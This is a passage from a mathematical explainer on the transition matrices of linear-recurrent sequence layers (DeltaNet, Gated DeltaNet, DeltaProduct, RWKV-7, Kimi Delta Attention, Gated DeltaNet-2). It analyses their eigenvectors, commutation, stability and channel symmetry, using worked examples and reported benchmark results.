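Multiplying the transition by the key gives

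$$A_t k_t = k_t - \beta_t k_t\,(k_t^{\top} k_t) = (1-\beta_t)\, k_t ,$$

and any vector $u$ orthogonal to the key gives $A_t u = u$. The eigenvalues are therefore $1-\beta_t$ once, along the key, and 1 in all the remaining $N-1$ dimensions. A matrix of this form is a *generalized Householder matrix*. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, describe how the write strength determines its geometry. At $\beta_t = 0$ the matrix is the identity, at 1 it is a projection that removes everything along the key, and at 2 it is a reflection that reverses the sign of everything along the key. The sigmoid keeps the standard DeltaNet between the first two.

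In a Mamba-1 channel, the eigenvectors are constant and each token sets the eigenvalues. In DeltaNet, $N-1$ of the eigenvalues are constant, and each token sets the remaining eigenvalue and its eigenvector. A list of the eigenvalues for every token of a text would therefore show only the write strengths, not the directions the layer erased.

The formula holds only for keys of length one. For other keys, the eigenvalue along the key is $1 - \beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2$, so with long keys it could fall below $-1$, and the content along the key would grow at every such token. The original DeltaNet divided each key by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This prevents growth but also weakens the erasure. A key with 128 equal entries then has a squared length of 1/128, so even a full write strength would remove less than one percent of the content along that key. Yang and colleagues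 divided by the Euclidean length instead. In their tests with 340-million-parameter models, this change alone lowered perplexity on WikiText from 31.12 to 28.03.

### When two transitions commute

Let two tokens have keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ of length one, with overlap $c = k_1 \cdot k_2$. Multiplying out their transitions in both orders gives

$$A_1 A_2 = I - \beta_1 k_1 k_1^{\top} - \beta_2 k_2 k_2^{\top} + \beta_1 \beta_2\, c\; k_1 k_2^{\top},$$

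$$A_2 A_1 = I - \beta_1 k_1 k_1^{\top} - \beta_2 k_2 k_2^{\top} + \beta_1 \beta_2\, c\; k_2 k_1^{\top}.$$

Only the last terms differ, so the commutator is

$$A_1 A_2 - A_2 A_1 = \beta_1 \beta_2\,(k_1 \cdot k_2)\,(k_1 k_2^{\top} - k_2 k_1^{\top}).$$

It is zero if one of the write strengths is zero, because that token then leaves the old content unchanged. It is also zero if the keys are orthogonal or parallel (including opposite). In the parallel case, this is because $k_1 k_2^{\top}$ and $k_2 k_1^{\top}$ are the same matrix. For every other pair of tokens, the order affects the result.

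To find out how much, write $k_2 = c\,k_1 + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;u$, where $u$ has length one and is orthogonal to $k_1$. The commutator becomes

$$\beta_1 \beta_2\; c\,\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\,(k_1 u^{\top} - u k_1^{\top}).$$

The matrix in the last bracket rotates the plane of the two keys by a right angle and sends everything orthogonal to that plane to zero. The order of the two tokens therefore affects only content in that plane, and the size of the effect is $\beta_1 \beta_2\,|c|\sqrt{1-c^2}$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the keys, this equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1\beta_2\,|\sin 2\theta|$. The effect is largest at 45 degrees, where the overlap is $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71) and the size is $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1\beta_2$. The factor multiplying $\beta_1\beta_2$ is 0.10 at an overlap of 0.1, 0.43 at 0.5, and 0.14 at 0.99.

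Each transition is symmetric and therefore diagonalizable, so a head's transitions share an eigenbasis exactly when they all commute. This happens only if all keys with a nonzero write strength lie along a single set of mutually orthogonal lines. With 128 key channels there are at most 128 such lines, so a key in a 129th direction produces a transition that fails to commute with at least one of the others. This condition is a severe restriction on a layer whose keys are continuous functions of its input.

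Two random directions in 128 dimensions have an overlap of roughly $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09, so the matrices for two tokens with unrelated keys nearly commute, and swapping the tokens changes little. The effect can be larger for related keys, which overlap more, and it can add up over the many pairs in a long text.

### Two keys at 45 degrees

Take the worst case in two dimensions, $k_1 = (1,0)$ and $k_2 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. With both write strengths equal to 1, the transitions are

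$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let one column of the state be $(0,1)$ and ignore what the two tokens write, since that is a separate term in the sum.

If $k_1$ comes first, it erases nothing, because $(0,1)$ is orthogonal to it. Then $k_2$ removes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the component of $(0,1)$ along $k_2$, and leaves $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A query at $k_1$ now returns $-\tfrac12$ instead of $0$. No token wrote this value at $k_1$; it results from erasing at $k_2$, which overlaps $k_1$.

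If $k_2$ comes first, the state becomes the same $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but then $k_1$ erases the first entry, leaving $(0,\tfrac12)$. The two results differ by $(\tfrac12, 0)$, which is the commutator applied to $(0,1)$.

The eigenvalues of the separate transitions do not determine this outcome. Each transition has eigenvalues 0 and 1, but their product in either order has eigenvalues 0 and $\tfrac12$. The eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ comes from the angle between the keys.

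With write strengths of 2 the discrepancy is greater:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both transitions are reflections with eigenvalues 1 and $-1$. Their product is a quarter turn with eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$, so it has no real eigenvectors. Multiplying them in the opposite order gives a quarter turn in the opposite direction. In general, two reflections whose keys are at an angle $\theta$ to each other combine into a rotation by $2\theta$.

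The standard DeltaNet cannot reach a write strength of 2. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) doubled the sigmoid so that the write strength ranges up to 2, because negative eigenvalues help a layer with tasks such as following swaps. Even when write strengths are at most 1, a product of several transitions can have a negative eigenvalue. The product of two transitions always has real, non-negative eigenvalues, but the product of three may not. For example, three transitions with write strength 1 and keys in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, applied in this order, send $(0.866, 0.5)$ to $(-0.108, -0.063)$, which is $-\tfrac18$ times the original. Together they reverse the sign of this stored content, although each one only erases and has no negative eigenvalue.

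Rochau notes that DeltaNet's transitions are symmetric with eigenvalues between $-1$ and 1 for any write strength from 0 to 2, so neither a single transition nor a product of them can lengthen a vector. As in Mamba, an edit to the state therefore never grows as the layer reads more tokens. In Mamba-1 the edit also stays in the mode where the researcher made it, but in DeltaNet its direction can change with each token. In the example above, an edit of size $\delta$ along $(0,1)$ becomes $(-\delta/2, \delta/2)$ after one token with key $k_2$, and its next direction depends on the next key.

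### The transport product needs the keys themselves

For a Mamba-1 channel, one running total of step sizes determines what happens to old content. DeltaNet has no such summary. Yang and colleagues use a classical representation of products of Householder matrices, which in the orientation used here reads

$$A_r \cdots A_2 A_1 = I - \sum_{i=1}^{r} k_i w_i^{\top}, \qquad w_r = \beta_r \Big( k_r - \sum_{i<r} (k_i \cdot k_r)\, w_i \Big).$$

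If all the keys are orthogonal, each $w_r$ is $\beta_r k_r$ and the tokens act independently. Otherwise each $w_r$ contains a correction for every earlier key that overlaps with $k_r$, and through those keys it depends indirectly on the keys before them. The product differs from the identity by a matrix of rank at most $r$, so a short stretch of text can change the old content along only a few directions. Determining those directions and the amount of change requires keeping the keys and their order.

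The representation made DeltaNet practical to train. Schlag and colleagues' algorithm processed tokens one after another, which wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Yang and colleagues split the text into chunks and computed the vectors $w_i$ within each chunk using matrix multiplications, without storing the full state at every token. Their DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, reached a WikiText perplexity of 16.87, compared with 17.06 for Mamba-1.

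### Gated DeltaNet: one decay factor for all directions

A DeltaNet token can erase at only one address. To empty a head with $N$ key channels, the layer would need $N$ tokens with mutually orthogonal keys and full write strength. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, therefore added a decay factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. In the equations of Cerruti and colleagues, the layer first shrinks the whole memory by this factor and then applies the delta rule to what is left:

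$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\,\big(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\big)^{\top}, \qquad A_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}).$$

The decay factor comes from Mamba-2. In *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, Liu and Gu (2026) write it as the exponential of the product of a negative learned constant and a positive, token-dependent number that corresponds to Mamba's step size. The transition is therefore Mamba-2's multiplied by DeltaNet's. It reduces to Mamba-2's when the write strength is zero and is close to DeltaNet's when the decay factor is near one.

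Multiplying DeltaNet's transition matrix by the scalar $\alpha_t$ does not change its eigenvectors. The eigenvalues become $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ along the key and $\alpha_t$ in every direction orthogonal to it. The commutator of two transitions and their product $A_1 A_2$ are both multiplied by $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, so relative to the old content that remains, order matters as much as it did in DeltaNet. Over many tokens, the decay factors multiply into a single scalar in front of DeltaNet's transport product.

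The eigenvectors still depend on each token's key when an exact solution replaces the gradient step. Longhorn, a related layer that Yang and colleagues include in their comparison, computes the new state in closed form by weighing the recall error against the distance from the old state. Its transition is $I - \epsilon_t k_t k_t^{\top}$ with $\epsilon_t = \beta_t/(1+\beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2)$. The key is still an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is now $1/(1+\beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for keys of any length.

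Yang and colleagues tested the two ways of forgetting in 1.3-billion-parameter models, which had to retrieve one planted item from a long text. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Task | Mamba-2 | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler, 8K tokens | 30.4 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Number in essays, 4K tokens | 56.2 | 18.6 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in essays, 4K tokens | 4.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

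Repetitive filler adds little new information to the memory, so DeltaNet has almost nothing to clear and keeps the passkey, while Mamba-2's decay erases it. Essays keep adding new content, which DeltaNet cannot discard in bulk, so it loses the number. In ordinary language modelling, the decay seems to matter more than the moving eigenvectors. WikiText perplexity was 17.71 for DeltaNet, 16.56 for Mamba-2, and 16.42 for Gated DeltaNet, which uses both mechanisms.

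### DeltaProduct: several keys per token

Siems and colleagues changed the number of steps instead. For each token, DeltaProduct computes $n_h$ keys, values and write strengths from separate weight matrices and takes $n_h$ gradient steps in succession, each on the recall error for its own key and value. The transition for the token is the product

$$A_t = (I - \beta_{t,n_h} k_{t,n_h} k_{t,n_h}^{\top}) \cdots (I - \beta_{t,1} k_{t,1} k_{t,1}^{\top}),$$

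which differs from the identity by a matrix of rank at most $n_h$. With $n_h = 1$ it is DeltaNet, and larger values approach an unrestricted matrix.

What took two tokens in the example at 45 degrees can now happen within one. With $n_h = 2$, those two keys and write strengths of 2, a single token turns a plane of the state by a right angle. With write strengths of 1, the token's transition is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},$$

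whose eigenvectors are $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$. They are no longer at right angles, and the second one is neither of the keys. In DeltaNet a researcher can at least read the relevant eigenvector of each token straight from its key. In DeltaProduct one has to compute it from all the keys of that token, and it may be complex. Everything orthogonal to all of the token's keys still passes through unchanged.

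The separate weight matrices are essential because, if a token's keys were identical, the product would collapse into a single generalized Householder matrix with eigenvalue $(1-\beta_{t,1})(1-\beta_{t,2})\cdots$ along the shared key. Siems and colleagues multiply the factors instead of subtracting all the terms $\beta_{t,j} k_{t,j} k_{t,j}^{\top}$ from the identity at once because the one-step version would always be symmetric, which excludes rotations, and could lengthen vectors. The product cannot lengthen vectors because none of its factors do. Computation grows in proportion to $n_h$, because the implementation treats each token as $n_h$ successive DeltaNet tokens. A gated version adds one decay factor per token, which affects the eigenvectors no more than it does in Gated DeltaNet.

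### Rotating keys and queries together

None of the transitions so far refers to the coordinate axes. They contain only keys, write strengths and decay factors. One can make this precise by rotating every key and every query by the same matrix $R$, with $R^{\top} R = I$:

$$k_t' = R k_t, \qquad q_t' = R q_t .$$

DeltaNet's transition becomes $I - \beta_t R k_t k_t^{\top} R^{\top} = R A_t R^{\top}$. If the old state has also rotated, so that $S_{t-1}' = R S_{t-1}$, then

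$$S_t' = R A_t R^{\top} R S_{t-1} + \beta_t R k_t v_t^{\top} = R S_t, \qquad S_t'^{\top} q_t' = S_t^{\top} R^{\top} R\, q_t = S_t^{\top} q_t .$$

Rotating an empty state leaves it unchanged, so the relation holds from the first token on and the rotation doesn't change any output. The same calculation works for Gated DeltaNet and DeltaProduct.

Any fixed invertible change of coordinates preserves the outputs. A rotation also keeps the model a DeltaNet, with unit keys and transitions of the same form. In linear attention and Mamba-2, one can apply any invertible matrix $M$ to the keys and its inverse transpose to the queries. The delta rule allows less freedom because it uses the key both to read the old value and to write the correction, and both uses have to transform in the same way.

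DeltaNet's recurrence, taken alone, has neither a common eigenbasis nor a privileged basis. Any rotated set of rows would describe the memory equally well.

The complete layer is different because of how it computes keys and queries. It multiplies the input by a weight matrix, applies a short convolution that mixes in the last few tokens, passes each entry through the activation function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$, and divides the resulting vector by its length. If the layer used only the weight matrix and the division, one could multiply the key and query weight matrices by the rotation $R$ and get the same model in rotated coordinates, because rotations preserve length. SiLU prevents this because it acts on each coordinate separately.

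If the vector just before the activation is $(2,-2)$, SiLU turns it into $(1.76, -0.24)$, and after the division the key is $(0.991, -0.134)$. Rotating this key by 45 degrees gives $(0.796, 0.606)$. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees before the activation gives $(2.83, 0)$, and the key becomes $(1, 0)$. The two keys are 37 degrees apart, so rotating the weights no longer rotates the keys in the same way. Reordering the channels is still harmless, but even reversing the sign of one channel is not, since SiLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. The convolution also distinguishes the channels, because it applies a separate filter to each.

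SiLU changes the distribution of keys. Liu and Gu derive their scaling rules for Gated DeltaNet without the activation and then caution that it makes the entries non-Gaussian. Independent Gaussian entries of equal variance have the same distribution in every rotated coordinate system, but SiLU removes this symmetry. If the inputs are standard normal, the average output is about 0.21, so the keys lean toward the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and two independent keys have an average overlap of about 0.12 instead of zero. For very large inputs, SiLU is close to $\max(x, 0)$, and the average overlap approaches $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Besides singling out the channels, SiLU therefore moves unrelated transitions further from commuting, at least before training has shaped the keys.

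It is unclear how much DeltaNet gains from this choice. With Euclidean normalization, Yang and colleagues measured WikiText perplexities of 28.24 for SiLU, 28.75 for ReLU and 28.03 for 1+ELU, the activation in the original DeltaNet. All three act on each coordinate separately, so the comparison does not test a DeltaNet with the full rotation symmetry.

The key channels, which are the rows of the state, thus form a privileged basis without being modes. For a researcher this means that asking what a single row represents is reasonable, but following that row through a text is not enough. A key of $(0.8, 0.6)$ with write strength 1 has the transition

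$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the first row keeps 0.36 of its old content and receives $-0.48$ times the second row. The rows would evolve independently only if every key had a single nonzero entry. All keys would then be parallel or orthogonal, and a head with $N$ key channels would have just $N$ separate addresses. In DeltaNet, the special status of the rows comes entirely from the computation of keys and queries, whereas RWKV-7's per-channel decay builds it into the transition.

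## RWKV-7: per-channel decay combined with key-dependent erasure

Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole memory at one rate, so its decay does not change the eigenvectors. RWKV-7 gives each key channel its own decay factor and also erases along a key. The decay alone would make the channel axes eigenvectors, and a DeltaNet erasure alone would make the key an eigenvector. When the two are combined, the eigenvectors are usually neither the channel axes nor the key.

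Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, write vectors as rows, so their transition multiplies the state from the right. In column form, the recurrence is

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + \tilde k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad A_t = \operatorname{diag}(w_t) - (a_t \odot k_t)\,k_t^{\top},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Four vectors replace DeltaNet's single key and write strength: the decay $w_t$, the learning rate $a_t$, the removal key $k_t$, which has length one, and the replacement key $\tilde k_t$. In a single value channel, the entry for key channel $i$ changes from $s_i$ to

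$$w_{t,i}\, s_i \;-\; a_{t,i}\, k_{t,i}\, r \;+\; \tilde k_{t,i}\, v, \qquad r = \sum_j k_{t,j}\, s_j .$$

$r$ is the value stored in the old memory at the removal key. The layer reads $r$ once, then subtracts a different multiple of it from each channel.

### How the layer computes the four vectors

Each channel's decay factor is $\exp(-e^{-0.5}\,\sigma(d))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $d$ depends on the current token and the one before it. The factor lies between 0.545 and 1, so the decay at one token removes at most 45% of a channel, whereas the gate in gated linear attention can clear a channel almost completely. Peng and colleagues chose the narrower range because it made training more stable.

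Each entry of $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and plays the role of DeltaNet's write strength for one channel. If $a_{t,i}$ is close to zero, the erasure removes almost nothing from channel $i$, even when the removal key points mostly along that channel.

The two keys come from one vector $p_t$, a linear function of the input. The layer forms the removal key by multiplying each entry of $p_t$ by a learned constant $\xi_i$ and dividing the result by its length. In the released models these constants range from about $-5.3$ to 9.4, so the removal key can have the opposite sign from $p_t$ in some channels. The layer forms the replacement key by multiplying each entry of $p_t$ by a number between $a_{t,i}$ and 1, where a learned constant sets the position between the two, and does not normalize the result. RWKV-7 can therefore erase at one address and write at another, whereas DeltaNet has to use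 the same key for both. Only the removal key enters the transition, so the replacement key does not affect the eigenvectors.

If all channels have the same decay $w$ and the same learning rate $a$, the transition becomes

$$A = w\Big(I - \frac{a}{w}\,k k^{\top}\Big),$$

which is Gated DeltaNet's transition with write strength $a/w$. Since $w$ can be as low as 0.545, this ratio can reach 1.83, while the sigmoid in the standard Gated DeltaNet stops at 1.

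### The eigenvalues of one transition

The matrix $A_t$ is not symmetric in general, because its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $-a_i k_i k_j$ and the mirrored entry is $-a_j k_i k_j$. Peng and colleagues prove that it still has a full set of real eigenvectors, that its eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and 1, and that at most one is negative.

The proof rescales the channels. Dropping the index $t$ and using the column form,

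$$B = \operatorname{diag}(a)^{-1/2}\, A\, \operatorname{diag}(a)^{1/2} = \operatorname{diag}(w) - u u^{\top}, \qquad u_i = \sqrt{a_i}\,k_i .$$

The rescaling multiplies the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ by $\sqrt{a_j/a_i}$, which turns both mirrored entries into $-\sqrt{a_i a_j}\,k_i k_j$. $B$ is therefore symmetric, and it has the same eigenvalues as $A$. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix lie between the smallest and the largest value that

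$$s^{\top} B s = \sum_i w_i s_i^2 - (u \cdot s)^2$$

takes over all vectors $s$ of length one. The sum lies between 0.545 and 1. The squared term lies between 0 and 1, because $\lVert u \rVert^2 = \sum_i a_i k_i^2$ is a weighted average of learning rates. The eigenvalues are therefore below 1 and above $0.545 - 1 = -0.455$. The theorem gives the wider interval because it also covers versions of the layer that multiply the erasure term by a constant of up to 1.545. The language models use a constant of 1.

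For any $s$ orthogonal to $u$, the squared term vanishes and $s^{\top} B s$ is positive. Such vectors fill all dimensions but one, which leaves room for only one negative eigenvalue. It occurs when

$$\sum_i \frac{a_i k_i^2}{w_i} > 1,$$

that is, when the learning rates exceed the decay factors in the channels that matter to the key. The layer then reverses the sign of some content, which a single DeltaNet token with a write strength of at most 1 cannot do. A full reflection, with eigenvalue $-1$, remains out of reach. Peng and colleagues allowed only part of the negative range because they saw training instabilities, and their construction for swapping two stored items needs a larger constant in front of the erasure term.

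The rescaling $\operatorname{diag}(a_t)^{1/2}$ shows that each transition is diagonalizable, but because it changes with the token, it does not provide shared coordinates for different tokens' transitions.

### Where the eigenvectors point

An eigenvector $x$ of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies

$$(\operatorname{diag}(w) - \lambda I)\,x = (a \odot k)\,(k^{\top} x).$$

The last bracket is a number. If it is not zero, one can set it to 1 by rescaling $x$ and solve for each entry:

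$$x = (\operatorname{diag}(w) - \lambda I)^{-1}(a \odot k), \qquad x_i = \frac{a_i k_i}{w_i - \lambda}.$$

Putting this back into $k^{\top} x = 1$ gives an equation for the eigenvalues alone:

$$1 = \sum_i \frac{a_i k_i^2}{w_i - \lambda}.$$

If all the decay factors differ and the key has no zero entries, this equation has exactly $N$ solutions. Between two neighboring decay factors, the sum rises from minus infinity to plus infinity and equals 1 once. Below the smallest decay factor, it rises from 0 to plus infinity and also equals 1 once. Every eigenvalue except the lowest therefore lies between two decay factors.

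The bracket $k^{\top} x$ is zero in two cases. If $k_i = 0$, the axis of channel $i$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $w_i$, because the erasure does not affect that channel. If two channels have the same decay, the combination of their axes that is orthogonal to the key is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is that decay.

Take two channels with $w = (0.9, 0.6)$, $k = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $a = (0.5, 0.5)$. The transition is

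$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalue equation becomes

$$1 = \frac{0.25}{0.9 - \lambda} + \frac{0.25}{0.6 - \lambda},$$

with solutions of about 0.79 and 0.21. The eigenvectors point along $(1, -0.57)$ and $(0.57, 1)$, about 30 degrees from the channel axes. With equal decays they would be $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, at 45 degrees from the axes, as in DeltaNet. The unequal decays pull them part of the way back. Raising both learning rates to 0.9 makes the lower eigenvalue negative, at $-0.17$.

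Now let a second token have the same key and learning rates but the two decays swapped, $w = (0.6, 0.9)$. Its transition is

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.65 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key and the eigenvalues are the same as before, but the eigenvector for 0.79 now points along $(0.57, -1)$, 31 degrees from its earlier direction. If the state contains one unit of the first token's slow mode, the second token turns it into 0.64 units of that mode and $-0.26$ units of the first token's fast mode.

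In this example, each token's eigenvectors are at right angles because the learning rates are equal. In general, the eigenvectors are not orthogonal. For example, with equal decays and $a = (0.9, 0.1)$, they are $(1,-1)$, which is orthogonal to the key, and $(0.9, 0.1)$, the direction of $a \odot k$. The angle between them is 51 degrees.

### The decay gate alone can break commutation

Suppose two tokens share the key and the learning rates, so that they also share the rank-one matrix $M = (a \odot k)\,k^{\top}$, and differ only in their decay matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$. Multiplying $D_1 - M$ and $D_2 - M$ in both orders and subtracting gives

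$$A_1 A_2 - A_2 A_1 = (D_2 - D_1)M - M(D_2 - D_1) = [D_2 - D_1,\, M].$$

If $\delta_i$ is the amount by which the second token's decay factor for channel $i$ exceeds the first token's, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $(\delta_i - \delta_j)\,a_i k_i k_j$. The two transitions commute only if the decay factors differ by the same amount in every channel that the key uses. In the example, $\delta = (-0.3, 0.3)$ and the commutator is

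$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For comparison, two DeltaNet tokens with write strengths of 0.5 reach at most 0.125.

In Mamba, a gate never moves the eigenvectors. In DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, two writes with the same key always commute, so their order does not affect how they change the old content. In RWKV-7, the order can affect the old content even when the keys are the same, because two tokens with the same key have different eigenvectors if their gates favor different channels.

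Different learning rates can also prevent two transitions from commuting. If the decays are equal in all channels and both tokens have the same key, the transitions commute only if one token's learning rates are a fixed multiple of the other's in the channels where the key is nonzero.

### Stable transitions can have an unstable product

A matrix that is not symmetric can lengthen a vector even if none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1. With learning rates close to $(1, 0)$, decay factors close to 1 and the key $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the transition is close to

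$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1, yet it sends $(0,1)$ to $(-0.5, 1)$, which is 12% longer.

As long as the learning rates stay the same from token to token, such lengthening cannot accumulate. One rescaling then makes every transition symmetric, and it cancels between successive factors:

$$A_t \cdots A_1 = \operatorname{diag}(a)^{1/2}\, B_t \cdots B_1\, \operatorname{diag}(a)^{-1/2}.$$

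No $B$ lengthens a vector, so the product can lengthen one by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{\min_i a_i}$, however long the text is. If the smallest learning rate is 0.01, the bound is 10. If the learning rates change from one token to the next, the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(a_{t+1})^{-1/2}\operatorname{diag}(a_t)^{1/2}$ remains between the factors and can stretch some channels at every step. Peng and colleagues prove stability only for constant learning rates. They kept token-dependent learning rates for their expressive power and report no problems with them in practice.

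A small example shows that the proof could not simply have dropped this condition. Let every decay factor be 0.99 and alternate two tokens:

| | Removal key | Learning rates | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd tokens | (0.5, 0.866) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 and 0.735 |
| Even tokens | (0.866, 0.5) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 and 0.735 |

All these values lie within the ranges that the theorem allows. Repeating either token alone makes the state shrink in the long run, but alternating them makes it grow. Starting from $(-0.90, 1)$, each pair multiplies the state by 1.20, so the first pair gives $(-1.08, 1.20)$. After ten pairs, the state is more than six times as long.

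Nothing suggests that a trained model produces such a sequence for long, and training would presumably make it less likely. But RWKV-7 lacks the guarantee, which Mamba and DeltaNet have, that an edit to the state never grows as the layer processes more tokens. A researcher who adds a small vector to an RWKV-7 state therefore has to measure whether it fades.

### Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2

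Later layers combine per-channel decay with a key in slightly different ways. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, presented with a 48-billion-parameter model, replaces Gated DeltaNet's single decay factor with a vector $\alpha_t$:

$$A_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,\operatorname{diag}(\alpha_t).$$

The layer first shrinks each channel by its own factor and then applies the delta rule to what remains. Kimi K3, Solar Open 2 and GLM-5.3-Flash use this layer, according to *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026).

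RWKV-7 comes close to the same design. If its learning rates are proportional to its decay factors, $a_t = \beta_t w_t$, its transition factors into $\operatorname{diag}(w_t)(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})$, which is KDA's two steps in the opposite order. The steps do not commute. Siems and colleagues find that the difference between the two orders has entries $\beta k_i k_j(\alpha_i - \alpha_j)$, which vanish when all the decay factors are equal, as in Gated DeltaNet.

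KDA's eigenvectors follow from the same calculation as RWKV-7's:

$$x_i = \frac{k_i}{\alpha_i - \lambda}, \qquad 1 = \beta \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i k_i^2}{\alpha_i - \lambda}.$$

With $\alpha = (0.9, 0.6)$, $\beta = 0.5$ and the key $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the eigenvalues are 0.78 and 0.35. The eigenvectors lie about 34 and 25 degrees from the two channel axes, so they are not quite at right angles to each other. For positive gates, rescaling by $\operatorname{diag}(\alpha)^{1/2}$ makes the transition symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. This rescaling also depends on the token, but stability does not depend on it here, because neither the decay nor the erasure can lengthen a vector, and so no product of KDA transitions can either.

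KDA still uses the scalar $\beta_t$ both for how much it erases and for how much it writes. Cerruti and colleagues note this limit, and Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, remove it. Their layer has an erase gate $b_t$ with one entry per key channel and a write gate $c_t$ with one entry per value channel:

$$S_t = \big(I - k_t (b_t \odot k_t)^{\top}\big)\operatorname{diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + k_t (c_t \odot v_t)^{\top}.$$

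If all entries of both gates have the same value, the layer is KDA. If the decay factors are also equal to each other, it is Gated DeltaNet. The write gate is not part of the transition matrix, so it does not affect the eigenvectors.

Gated DeltaNet-2's erase gate resembles RWKV-7's learning rate but acts on the other side of the rank-one term. RWKV-7's learning rate determines which channels lose content. The erase gate determines which channels the layer reads to decide how much to subtract, and the layer then subtracts along the full key. For example, with the key $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, no decay, and a gate of $(1,0)$ in both layers (a limiting case for RWKV-7), RWKV-7 turns $(0,1)$ into $(-0.5, 1)$, while Gated DeltaNet-2 leaves it unchanged. RWKV-7 turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.5, 0)$, while Gated DeltaNet-2 turns it into $(0.5,-0.5)$, adding content to a channel that was empty.

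In column form, the two transitions are transposes of each other when $a = \alpha \odot b$, so they have the same eigenvalues but usually different eigenvectors. Siems and colleagues group the two layers under one formula, which works for questions about eigenvalues but not for following content through the state. They also point out that both layers can lengthen vectors with their default settings.

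The third column of the table shows when two tokens with the same key and erasure settings but different decay factors have transition matrices that commute. This depends only on the channels where the key is nonzero.

| Layer | Transition | Condition for commuting | Can one token lengthen the state's old content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha\,(I - \beta k k^{\top})$ | always | no |
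| KDA | $(I - \beta k k^{\top})\operatorname{diag}(\alpha)$ | decay factors in the same ratio in all channels | no |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | $(I - k(b \odot k)^{\top})\operatorname{diag}(\alpha)$ | decay factors in the same ratio in all channels | yes |
| RWKV-7 | $\operatorname{diag}(w) - (a \odot k)k^{\top}$ | decay factors differ by the same amount in all channels | yes |

The benefit of the extra gates for ordinary language modelling is uncertain. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' comparison of models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on nine tasks was 52.1% for Gated DeltaNet, 52.3% for KDA and 53.1% for Gated DeltaNet-2. Siems and colleagues used the same recipe to train a KDA with a bounded gate range, which reached 54.1%. How a layer computes its decay, or another implementation detail, may therefore matter more than which of these transitions it uses.

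### In what sense the channels are still special

In DeltaNet, only the computation of keys and queries singles out the channels. RWKV-7 applies no activation function to its keys, but its per-channel decay singles out the channels in the recurrence. One can still reorder the channels, reverse their signs (which DeltaNet does not allow), or rescale them. Rescaling preserves the form of the rank-one term if the removal key and the learning rates change to match and the learning rates stay below 1.

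Siems and colleagues give a helpful way to picture the diagonal part. If $e_i$ is the axis of channel $i$, then

$$\operatorname{diag}(\alpha) = \big(I - (1-\alpha_1)\,e_1 e_1^{\top}\big) \cdots \big(I - (1-\alpha_N)\,e_N e_N^{\top}\big).$$

Each factor is a DeltaNet erasure whose key is a channel axis and whose write strength is $1 - \alpha_i$. For each token, KDA therefore performs $N$ erasures along fixed axes and one along a key that depends on the token.

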